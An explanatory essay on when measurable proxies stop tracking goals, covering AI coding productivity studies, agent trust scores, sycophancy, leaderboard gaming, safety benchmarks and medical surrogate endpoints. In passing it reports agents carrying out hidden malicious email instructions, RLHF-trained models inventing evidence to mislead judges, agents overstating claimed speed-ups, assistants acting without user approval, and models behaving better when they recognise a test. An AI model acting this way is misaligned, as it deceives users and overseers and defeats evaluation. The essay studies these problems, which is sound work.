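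He, Agarwal and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. They point out that the merge rate is a poor guide to quality when the way people decide on merges has changed. They put more weight on reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but total pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8, so reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. If thinner review had let in many more bad changes, the teams would have had to undo a larger share.

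This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but a slow decline could go undetected. Developers revert a change if they notice the damage, trace it to that change and can undo the change without breaking later work. They are more likely to repair an old fault with a new pull request, which adds to throughput. With fewer people reading the code, they may also take longer to notice faults. He, Agarwal and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests were less often reverts themselves, but the records do not link each revert to the change it undid, so they don't show how often AI-written pull requests were later reverted.

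The researchers also checked whether developers tended to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks of merging an AI-written change. Bug fixes were no more likely than new features. The researchers call this result suggestive because they did not know which files each change had touched.

If reverts are an adequate measure of quality, the average quality of a change stayed the same while throughput doubled. This is flattening if the goal is quality per change, though the company would still have benefited, because it received about twice as many sound changes. If the goal is human scrutiny of the code, the result is a reversal, because the share of changes with a written human comment fell by almost half. Whether that loss matters depends on how well the automated reviewers work, which researchers have only begun to study.

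The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. In repositories from before 2022, the estimated gain from adoption was 12% and not statistically significant. He, Agarwal and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound on what other firms should expect.

### From code to software that people use

A merged change is only useful once it reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers from writing code to releasing finished versions. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. This avoids comparing adopters with people who may have been using AI privately, but differences between the two years could affect the results.

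With all generations of AI tools combined, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. The table gives separate estimates for autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and for agents that work alongside the developer.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
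| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The count of lines is the least trustworthy, because agents often write longer code than the job needs. Demirer and colleagues attribute the rest of the pattern to bottlenecks, since people still have to test, review and release what the tools write. They fit a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If human effort stays the same, their fitted values give

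Y = (0.75X⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3),

where X is the output of one stage and Y the output of the next, each as a multiple of its level before AI. Doubling X raises Y by 43%, and even an unlimited X raises it by only 59%. The model is highly simplified, as Demirer and colleagues say, and they fitted it to the autocomplete figures alone. Agents do better than it predicts at the middle stages, probably because they also help with tasks beyond writing code.

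Commits and releases both rose, but a company that measured finished software by counting commits would have overestimated its progress about sixfold.

Demirer and colleagues also examined app stores. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month until early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the apps released each month did not attract more total use in their first three months than earlier groups had. The same was true of Google's Play Store, and downloads of new Chrome extensions kept falling. If the goal is software that people use, progress toward it flattened even as Apple's store received more apps. The store data are weaker evidence about cause than the developer data because they compare earlier months with later ones without a control group.

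Flat use doesn't prove that the new apps were bad, because people have limited time and a good app can go unnoticed in a crowded store. The share of new iPhone apps that collected ten ratings within three months fell by a third, from about 21% to 14%, and Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether low quality or crowding was responsible. The number of apps that reached ten ratings may still have grown, because the number of new apps at least doubled by the end of the period.

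### Merging as a proxy

A merge usually requires a maintainer's approval, so it should be a better sign of quality than a passing test. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in early 2025 against 567 that the same developers made without it.

| | With Claude Code | Without it |
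|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Merged without revision, as a share of those merged | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Merged without revision, as a share of all | 46% | 53% |

Fewer than half of the AI-assisted pull requests were merged as submitted, and developers' revisions were most often bug fixes. The merge rate is therefore much higher than the share of work that was finished when submitted. But the gap was almost as large for the developers' other work, so little of it is specific to AI. The developers also chose which of the agent's attempts to submit, and may have discarded the worst.

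The acceptance rate is lower when agents propose bug fixes. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) found that maintainers rejected 1,497 of 3,225 fixes (46%) by four agents in popular projects (those with more than 100 GitHub stars).

Some pull requests are merged with no recorded human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites Duma and colleagues' finding that 61.4% of agent-written pull requests have no record of human review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), the same researchers compared agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects. Among pull requests with any recorded review, AI was the only reviewer for 57.6% of the agents' and 52.9% of the humans'. A maintainer may read a change without leaving a comment, so these figures overstate how much code nobody checked.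 But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, not assessments of the code.

When people do review AI-written code, it may take them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. At the company with the doubling target, the number of rounds did not differ, but AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. A count of merges doesn't measure the extra rounds or the extra time.

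In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether merged changes delivered the improvements claimed for them. They studied 1,262 pull requests in which an agent claimed to have made a program faster or less wasteful. Maintainers had merged 57% of those that were no longer open. The researchers then ran 30 of the merged changes. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three improved the program by less than claimed, and nine produced no significant gain or made the program worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests did not cover.

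This is a level gap, with about 40% of the merged fixes falling short. The sample had only 30 fixes, so the true share that delivers could plausibly be between about 42% and 75%. The researchers also chose fixes that came with a change to the tests, so the sample may not represent merged fixes in general.

Whether a fix was merged did give some indication of whether it worked. Qi, Li and colleagues managed to run 23 rejected fixes, and the claim held up for only six. But they chose and tested the rejected fixes differently from the merged ones, so the two success rates are not strictly comparable. Acceptance also depended heavily on the agent's track record in the project, rising with it from between 31% and 37% to 70%, whereas fixes that came with tests were no more likely to be accepted than others. A maintainer who has had good results from an agent may reasonably trust it, but a high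 merge rate then partly reflects earlier merges.

Qi, Li and colleagues cite a study by Cynthia and colleagues of 1,210 merged pull requests for ordinary bug fixes, which concluded that a merge is a weak indicator of the quality of the code afterwards. This too is evidence of a gap between merge rates and quality, but none of these studies shows that quality falls as merge rates rise.

### Why maintainers turn down AI-written changes

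A rejection is an imperfect measure too. Abujadallah and colleagues read the discussions of 306 rejected bug fixes and sorted them by reason.

| Reason for rejection | Number |
|---|---|
| No clear reason | 151 |
| Closed automatically after a period of inactivity | 53 |
| Another change had replaced it | 18 |
| Low priority, or otherwise no longer relevant | 5 |
| Wrong, incomplete or unsuitable fix | 31 |
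| The agent failed or reached a usage limit | 26 |
| Failed automatic checks, or broke something else | 22 |

Only 53 of the 306 fixes, about one in six, clearly failed because of the code. Some of the 151 fixes rejected without explanation probably did too. Unlike the maintainers who reviewed patches for METR, a busy maintainer in a live project can let a pull request expire without reading it. A low merge rate may therefore understate how many of an agent's fixes work, although a high rate can also overstate it.

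Some maintainers now label submissions as "AI slop", meaning low-value AI-generated work. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for such labels and found 1,786 labelled pull requests in 76 of them. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, then stayed near that level through July. Maintainers rarely merged these pull requests and typically closed them within three days.

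Most maintainers gave no reason for turning down a submission, and the rest gave reasons ranging from a failed build to a feeling that the work looked AI-generated. Contributors had disclosed their use of AI in only 14% of cases. Output has gone up for a contributor who counts submissions, but maintainers have more unwanted work to read and turn down. If the goal is useful contributions, these submissions show flattening at best, and a reversal if reading them takes time away from better ones.

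However, Raskin and colleagues could count only the submissions that maintainers had labelled. Part of the rise may come from more projects adopting the label, and projects that close such submissions without comment do not appear. Two of the 76 projects account for 42% of the total, so most had only a few.

### Faults that appear after the study ends

If a team had merged the hypothetical one-date calendar patch in 2025, every study in this section would have counted it as a success, because the next crash would not come until 2028. Security holes can also stay hidden until somebody exploits them, and code that nobody fully understands causes problems only when somebody has to change it.

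The studies cover short periods by comparison. He, Miller and colleagues followed the effects of Cursor for about six months after adoption, and Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps for three months. The company's records end ten months after it set its target. Its share of AI-written pull requests rose fastest after November 2025, so much of the AI-written code was less than six months old when the data ended. He, Agarwal and colleagues also cite research suggesting that heavy reliance on AI can weaken developers' skills and their understanding of their own code. Such losses might not slow a team until the tools fail on a hard problem or an experienced colleague leaves.

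Early evidence on how AI-written code ages is mixed. He, Agarwal and colleagues cite a study in which agents' code changed more after it was merged than human code did. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites an analysis by Rahman and Shihab in which developers modified agents' code less often than human code, but their modifications were more likely to correct a mistake. A low rate of change could mean that the code is sound, or that developers avoid touching it.

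## Trust scores, user approval and safety ratings

A company choosing an AI system has to decide whether to rely on it years before seeing how well the system's work holds up. The company may go by a trust score, by how much existing users like the system, or by its results on safety tests. Each of these can improve without the system becoming more deserving of trust.

### Trust and trustworthiness

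Trust is an attitude people have towards a system, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* that we can't infer how trustworthy something is from how much people trust it. She says that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit can be wrong, though marketers sometimes suggest otherwise. Professional investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions, while some parents distrusted a measles vaccine that was much safer than the disease.

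Suppose a company adds a green "verified" tick beside every patch its repair tool writes, without changing how the tool works. Users will probably trust the tool more and rate it higher. If the company instead fixes a security hole in the tool that nobody had noticed, the tool becomes more trustworthy but its ratings stay the same.

O'Neill also points out that people usually need to know whether a particular claim or promise is reliable, and rarely need a judgement of someone's overall trustworthiness. A shop that wants an AI agent to issue refunds should therefore find out how the agent handles refunds, which a general trust score may hardly reflect.

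She doesn't reject ratings altogether, because people who can't inspect something themselves need evidence they can understand. A clean audit can help an investor decide where to put savings. But simple scores rest on hidden assumptions. A league table that counts exam passes, for example, gives a pass in any subject the same weight.

### Ten components in one score

*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) describes a trust score for AI agents, developed under an internship programme of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The software records everything an agent does during a task, including its use of tools such as a flight search. Fixed checks and a language model then score ten components from 0 to 100, and the trust score is a weighted sum of those scores.

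| Weight of each | Components |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | Preserving the user's instructions; correct output from tools |
| 0.10 | Planning; choice of tools; correct use of tools; safety reasoning |
| 0.08 | Memory; faithful reporting of what tools returned; security |
| 0.06 | Execution integrity (keeping to the expected way of working) |

Nag and colleagues capped the trust score because a weighted sum can stay high when nine results are good and one is a severe failure. If security, faithful reporting or execution integrity scores 29.9 or less, the trust score can't exceed 30.

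If all ten components have equal weight, an agent that scores 90 on nine of them and 25 on security averages 83.5, and the cap cuts this to 30. With a security score of 35, the cap would not apply and the trust score would be 84.5. An agent with 35 for security is hardly safer than one with 25, but its trust score is almost three times as high.

Above the threshold, security has little effect on the trust score. With the framework's default weights and the other nine components at 90, raising security from 30 to 90 adds only 4.8 points. A developer who wanted a higher score would have a strong reason to get security just past the threshold but little reason to improve it further.

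The other seven components have no cap. When an attacker's instructions replace the user's, the agent scores close to zero for preserving the user's instructions. It would still have a trust score of 76.5 with zero on that component and 90 on the rest. A successful attack would usually lower the security score too, but the cap applies only if that score falls below 30.

Nag and colleagues tested five models on nine tasks, several of which contained an attack. GPT-5's score was capped on two tasks, one involving an email with hidden instructions and the other an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules. It averaged 95 on the other seven, for an overall trust score of 80.6. The cap applies only within each task, so averaging across tasks hid the critical failures again. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 95.1 overall but led GPT-5 by less than a point on those seven tasks.

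Some scores also conflict with the framework's own labels for the agents' behaviour. On the email task, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91 even though the framework labelled its behaviour "unsafe compliance", meaning it understood a malicious instruction and carried it out. GPT-5 scored 30 on the same task, and its label meant it had avoided the attack only through incompetence. Both models also received the "unsafe compliance" label on a trip-planning task that contained no attack, with scores of 91 and 90.

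Each model attempted each task only once, and Claude Sonnet 5 was both the judge and the top-ranked model. Nag and colleagues acknowledge both limitations, which make the ranking weak evidence of which model deserves more trust.

The detailed results are more useful than the ranking. Sarvam 105B and Llama 3.3 70B both scored far below the leaders, but for different reasons. By the framework's labels, Sarvam knowingly carried out malicious instructions on four tasks, while Llama caused no harm on five because it failed to understand what to do. A pass rate would count all of these as failures, although Sarvam needs better defences and Llama needs more ability. A buyer comparing dozens of agents can still use the composite score to shorten the list before looking at the components.

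### Averages, minimums and passing every check

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, call it trust inflation when a combined score suggests more confidence than the weakest piece of evidence can support. In their example, a model scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.41 for factuality, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence. The average of 0.79 makes the system look competent, but fluent and coherent answers are of little use if their facts are wrong.

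They recommend a cautious rule, such as taking the lowest score, when failure on one component undermines the others. Averaging is easier to defend when the components are independent, as when a model's poor Spanish does not make its English worse.

The table compares their example, system A, with two invented systems under three rules.

| System | Component scores | Average | Minimum | All at least 0.70? |
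|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92, 0.41, 0.95, 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.41 | No |
| B | 0.74, 0.72, 0.78, 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.72 | Yes |
| C | 0.95, 0.69, 0.96, 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.69 | No |

Averaging the scores puts A ahead of B despite A's poor factuality. Ranking by the minimum score corrects this, but it also puts B ahead of C, which is much better on three components and only 0.03 worse on the fourth, a difference that could easily be noise. Requiring every score to reach 0.70 accepts only B and treats C's near miss the same as A's serious failure.

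Requiring a system to pass every check, as the four-check audit of agents' recorded passes did, also rejects more good systems as checks are added. If each of ten independent checks wrongly fails a good system 5% of the time, about 40% of good systems will fail at least one. The rule suits cases where using a bad system would do far more harm than rejecting a good one.

A compromise is to sort the scores from best to worst and give the worse ones more weight. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, system A scores 0.71, between its average and its minimum. Gilda and Gilda favour the minimum where safety is critical but allow different rules for different purposes. They mainly demand that evaluators state which rule they used.

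Ranking models by their lowest test score instead of their average can change the order considerably. Gilda and Gilda ranked 54 models both ways on HELM Lite, a public set of ten tests. No model was in the top five on both lists, and one model moved 21 places. On a smaller leaderboard with 22 models and five tests, four of the top five stayed the same.

Part of the difference on HELM Lite probably comes from the tests' different scales. The weakest scores included a 0.26 on a translation test that measures overlap with a reference translation, so even a good translation can score low. Ranking models by their lowest score may therefore mostly compare their translations. An evaluator needs to put the components on comparable scales before taking the minimum.

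Gilda and Gilda would also cap any score based on a language model's judgement at 0.70. This cap would remove the whole difference between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in the agent trust scores from India. But their evidence for 0.70 is indirect, and they describe such caps as defaults that other researchers would need to calibrate.

### What users approve of

User ratings avoid the need to choose weights, because each user decides what matters. But users can only rate what they notice, and many like a system that agrees with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or side with them even when doing so goes against the facts or good judgement.

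In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

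Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy yet and decided to go by the positive signals from users. The released model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

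The trial with users was not an independent check on the training, because OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such trials, and the training had rewarded the same ratings. If that reward teaches a model to please people at the expense of good advice, the model will still score better in a trial that counts those ratings.

The episode looks like a reversal, with approval rising while the quality of the advice fell. But OpenAI published no figures for either and had changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. In its first post about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

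Controlled experiments give clearer evidence that people prefer sycophantic answers. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,604 people to a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. About half imagined themselves in a dispute where readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a single answer from the AI. The others had a live conversation with it about a conflict from their own lives. The table shows how sycophancy affected their average ratings.

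| | Imagined dispute | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. If the goal is advice that helps people recognise when they are wrong, a developer who chose between the two versions by user ratings would pick the worse one. The evidence that it is worse is stronger for the imagined disputes, because in the real ones nobody had heard the other side and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Both experiments measured only what people said they would do.

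More sycophancy does not always bring more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used different instructions to create one objective, one ordinary and two sycophantic versions of GPT-5.4-mini. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, accuracy was 81.9% for the objective version, 59.6% for the ordinary one and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one.

In two studies, 398 people used one of the versions to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one.

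Participants therefore trusted the ordinary version more than a version that was better at resisting pressure. They had little chance to notice the difference, because the accuracy figures came from a separate benchmark and the discussion topics were matters of opinion, such as a four-day working week. On the email task, approval varied between versions even though the quality of the finished emails, which was the goal, did not differ significantly.

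People's trust may closely track the faults they can see. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, showed 30 people records of an assistant's work over a simulated week. In one record, the user had asked the assistant to get confirmation before adding anything to a calendar. When an assistant acted without the approval its user wanted, participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale, even though the work was correct. It rose by only 1.27 points when the assistant went back to respecting the user's wishes.

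### Training a model on people's approval

A model trained to win approval might also learn to make its mistakes harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that this happened in an experiment. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training against a reward model.

Their models either answered questions about long stories, giving an argument for each answer, or wrote short programs. For the story questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the models for passing the two easiest tests. Human judges then had three minutes to assess each answer and ten minutes for each program.

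| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Judges' error rate, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. When the reward was based on similar answers, the judges were wrong more often than chance. The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the judges' own tests.

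Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since cast serious doubt on these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report that the training code cut each story to its first 482 tokens, although the average story had about 5,000, so in most cases the model could not have determined the right answer. The reward model saw none of the story and could only score how convincing the argument sounded.

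Chandna and colleagues corrected these faults and repeated one of the three experiments with a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose substantially along with the reward. When they put the faults back but kept the newer model, accuracy was much lower, though it no longer fell during training as it had in their rerun of the original code. So both the missing text and the choice of model seem to have mattered. They did not repeat the human judging or the other two experiments.

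The original researchers replied that many training systems cut long texts, and that they had withheld the story from one of the reward models to imitate judges with little time. That is reasonable to study, but it differs from the standard training their paper claimed to test, so the experiment is now weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and they note that training on user feedback has already caused such problems in real products.

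Other evidence suggests that training on preferences encourages sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's RLHF data in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. It also cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training increased sycophancy, while greater size and reasoning training made models more resistant to it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the effect to flaws in the preference data that training amplifies.

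### Votes on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a widely used ranking, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operators turn the votes into ratings. Visitors choose their own prompts, so developers can't memorise a fixed set of answers, but the votes measure what people prefer after a quick look.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argued that Chatbot Arena's ranking favoured a few large companies, which could test several unreleased versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The paper also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, which they could use to tune their models to its visitors' tastes.

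The operators replied that in 2024 they had publicly described their policy on testing unreleased models, and that one company's choice to submit more versions does not make the process unfair to another. They also disputed some of the paper's figures and simulations.

Publishing the best of many results inflates a score through the regressional mechanism. If 27 equally good versions had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes on the released model would gradually remove this error, but not the effect of choosing a version because visitors liked its style, since new visitors would probably like the style too. Visitors would really prefer that version, but it might be no more accurate than the ones the company discarded.

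### Safety scores that follow general ability

A higher score on a safety benchmark may simply mean that a model is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of general tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of dozens of models. Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with this score, so a company could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety. Some benchmarks didn't follow this pattern, and more capable models tended to do worse on tests of dangerous knowledge.

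A safety score can be valid even if it correlates with ability. A model that knows more will repeat fewer falsehoods, which benefits anyone who wants true answers. But the same score would be poor evidence that the model won't deliberately deceive anyone, because deception also requires ability.

A similar problem affects trust ratings by language models. Besides their study with people, Oh and colleagues tested 23 combinations of models and supporting software as personal assistants. Two language models rated how much the user could trust each assistant, and these ratings correlated at 0.70 with task performance. Task performance correlated at only 0.34 with how often the assistants respected the user's wishes about acting without approval.

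Claude Opus 5 scored 4.60 out of 5 for perceived technical competence and 4.72 for being understandable, but it respected those wishes only 52.4% of the time. The human participants, by contrast, lost trust after a single unapproved action. Some of the 0.70 correlation is built in, because technical competence is one of the five qualities in the trust rating. Even so, a buyer who relied on the rating alone could easily miss that the assistant often oversteps.

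### When a model recognises the test

A good result on a safety test is only reassuring if the model would behave the same way outside the test. In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported that a model's awareness of being tested, identified from its written reasoning, had risen from 2% to 20.6% over one training run. They also found evidence that this awareness affects behaviour, as models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested.

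Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it recognises 2% of its tests, it will misbehave in 4.9% of all its tests. If it recognises 20.6%, that figure falls to about 4.0%. The safety score would then show almost a fifth less misbehaviour, although the model's behaviour in ordinary use would be unchanged.

This calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every test. If it mostly recognises the tests in which it would otherwise misbehave, the results could be much more misleading. With awareness at 20.6%, it could in principle recognise all of those tests, which make up 5% of the total, and get a perfect score. True awareness may also be higher than reported, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

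## Statistical tests of whether a proxy still tracks its goal

Medical researchers have been testing proxies longer than anyone in software. Patients want to live longer or keep their sight, but a trial that waits for enough deaths can take a decade and thousands of volunteers. Researchers therefore often measure a surrogate endpoint, a proxy such as blood pressure or tumour size that changes sooner or is easier to observe. Their tests of whether a surrogate tracks its goal also apply to pass rates and bug counts.

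### Prentice's conditions

In the 1980s, many researchers would accept a measure as a surrogate if it correlated well with the outcome they cared about. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition. A test of whether the treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true outcome. Three conditions make this work:

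- Prognosis: the surrogate must carry information about the true outcome. If blood pressure is the surrogate for heart disease, people with different blood pressure must have different risks of heart disease.
- Capture: once we know a patient's history on the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient had must tell us nothing more about the risk.
- No exact cancelling: a treatment's effects on the surrogate must not offset each other, for instance by raising the risk of some patients exactly as much as they lower the risk of others. Prentice thought this assumption usually harmless.

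The capture condition is hard to meet. It requires that, once a patient's surrogate history S(t) up to time t is known, the treatment x makes no difference to the rate λ at which the true outcome (such as death) occurs at that time. In Prentice's notation, this is λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t)). For software, it would mean that patches that pass the tests go wrong equally often, whoever or whatever wrote them. The invented team with the 40-hour week violated this condition, because a closed bug was eight times as likely to have a faulty fix when the team rushed.

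A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular comparisons. Prentice gives the example of blood pressure, which may work as a surrogate when comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure but is unlikely to work when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a pass rate might be a fair way to compare two prompts given to one model, but not to compare an agent that can read the official fix with one that can't.

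The capture condition can be hard to meet even with a sensible surrogate. Prentice considered judging screening programmes by diagnoses of advanced breast cancer instead of waiting for deaths. Defining "advanced" is difficult because the definition has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that women with an advanced cancer face the same risk whether or not they had screening.

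To check the condition, researchers need data on both the surrogate and the true outcome. They fit a model to test whether the treatment still predicts the outcome after accounting for the surrogate. A small trial may miss a remaining treatment effect, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the condition holds. Molenberghs et al. (2002) note that Prentice's criteria are hard to verify and match his definition exactly only when both endpoints are yes-or-no. Passing the check also doesn't establish a causal link, because the surrogate and the outcome may have common causes that the model leaves out.

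Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic". He cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, a large trial that improved people's blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol but did not produce the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. He suggested that the full benefit of lowering a risk factor may take a long time to appear, and may never make up for the years at higher risk.

### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

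People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress these beats also prevent deaths. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients who had six or more extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. The drugs suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them (75%). The researchers randomly assigned only these patients to a drug or a placebo, so the treatment had already worked, as measured by the proxy, for everyone in the comparison.

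The table shows what happened to patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, over an average of ten months.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary report: death from arrhythmia, or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| Preliminary report: death from any cause | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Final analysis: death from any cause | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

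The final counts, from NEJM Journal Watch, amount to roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. In the preliminary figures, patients on the drugs died 2.5 times as often, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 4.5, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the drug group was much sicker to begin with. The researchers stopped this part of the trial. In a later summary, the American College of Cardiology concludes that doctors should no longer treat such patients solely to suppress these beats.

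This is a clear reversal, but the researchers could not explain the extra deaths. Suppressing the beats may be dangerous, or the two drugs may have harmed the heart in some other way. In either case, the capture condition failed, because whether patients received a drug or a placebo affected their survival in a way that the heartbeat count did not reflect.

### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, called this kind of result a surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. VanderWeele (2013) points out in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* that a strong correlation between surrogate and outcome does not rule this out. According to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), the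 paradox can occur even when a better surrogate causes a better outcome on average.

VanderWeele identified three possible causes, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* restates as questions to ask before relying on a surrogate. The treatment may cause harm that bypasses the surrogate. The surrogate and the outcome may move together only because something else affects both. Or the people whose surrogate changes under treatment may not be the people who would benefit from that change.

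In the heart trial, damage to the heart muscle might have caused both the extra beats and the sudden deaths. Suppressing the beats would then not have reduced the risk of death. That could explain a lack of benefit, but not a death rate that more than doubled, so the drugs probably did some direct harm too.

An invented example shows how the third cause works. A company has 100 software projects and uses the number of automated tests as a proxy for reliability. In 60 projects, ten more tests prevent one fault a month. In the other 40, the tests are so fragile that developers neglect other checks to keep them running, and ten more tests cause one extra fault a month. If every project added ten tests, the company would have 20 fewer faults a month, so more tests are better on average. The company then buys a tool that writes tests, but it works only in the 40 projects with fragile tests. It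 adds 400 tests there, which cause 40 extra faults a month.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. A higher surrogate must go with a better outcome in each group. The treatment must shift the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, not just its average. And at any given level of the surrogate, treated patients must do at least as well as untreated ones. The company's tool violates the last condition, because among projects with the same number of tests, those that used the tool to reach that number would tend to have more faults.

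*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) points out that a surrogate can violate such conditions without the paradox occurring. It also points out that researchers can check the conditions only in a past study that measured the true outcome, while the decision concerns a new study that did not.

Hsiao and colleagues therefore measure how far the relationship between surrogate and outcome would have to shift before the new treatment became harmful. They generate many variations of the relationship found in the old study, all within a set distance of it. They then apply each variation to the surrogate values from the new study and count how often the implied effect on the outcome is harmful. If only extreme variations produce harm, the surrogate is probably safe to use. The analyst still has to decide how much variation is plausible, and can't determine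 that from the new study's data.

Surrogates sometimes work. American regulators approved Jardiance, a diabetes drug, because it lowered blood glucose, and Hsiao and colleagues report that later results showed fewer deaths from heart disease. Regulators approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it reduced plaque in the brain, but later results showed no effect on how patients fared, and the manufacturer withdrew it. In that case the relationship between proxy and goal flattened rather than reversed, at least on the outcomes measured.

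### From individual patients to whole trials

A surrogate can predict which patients will do well without predicting which treatments will help. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with breast cancer. When patients have drug treatment before surgery, the tissue removed sometimes contains no remaining cancer, which doctors call a pathological complete response. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had a recurrence or other serious event at less than half the rate of those without one (hazard ratio 0.44).

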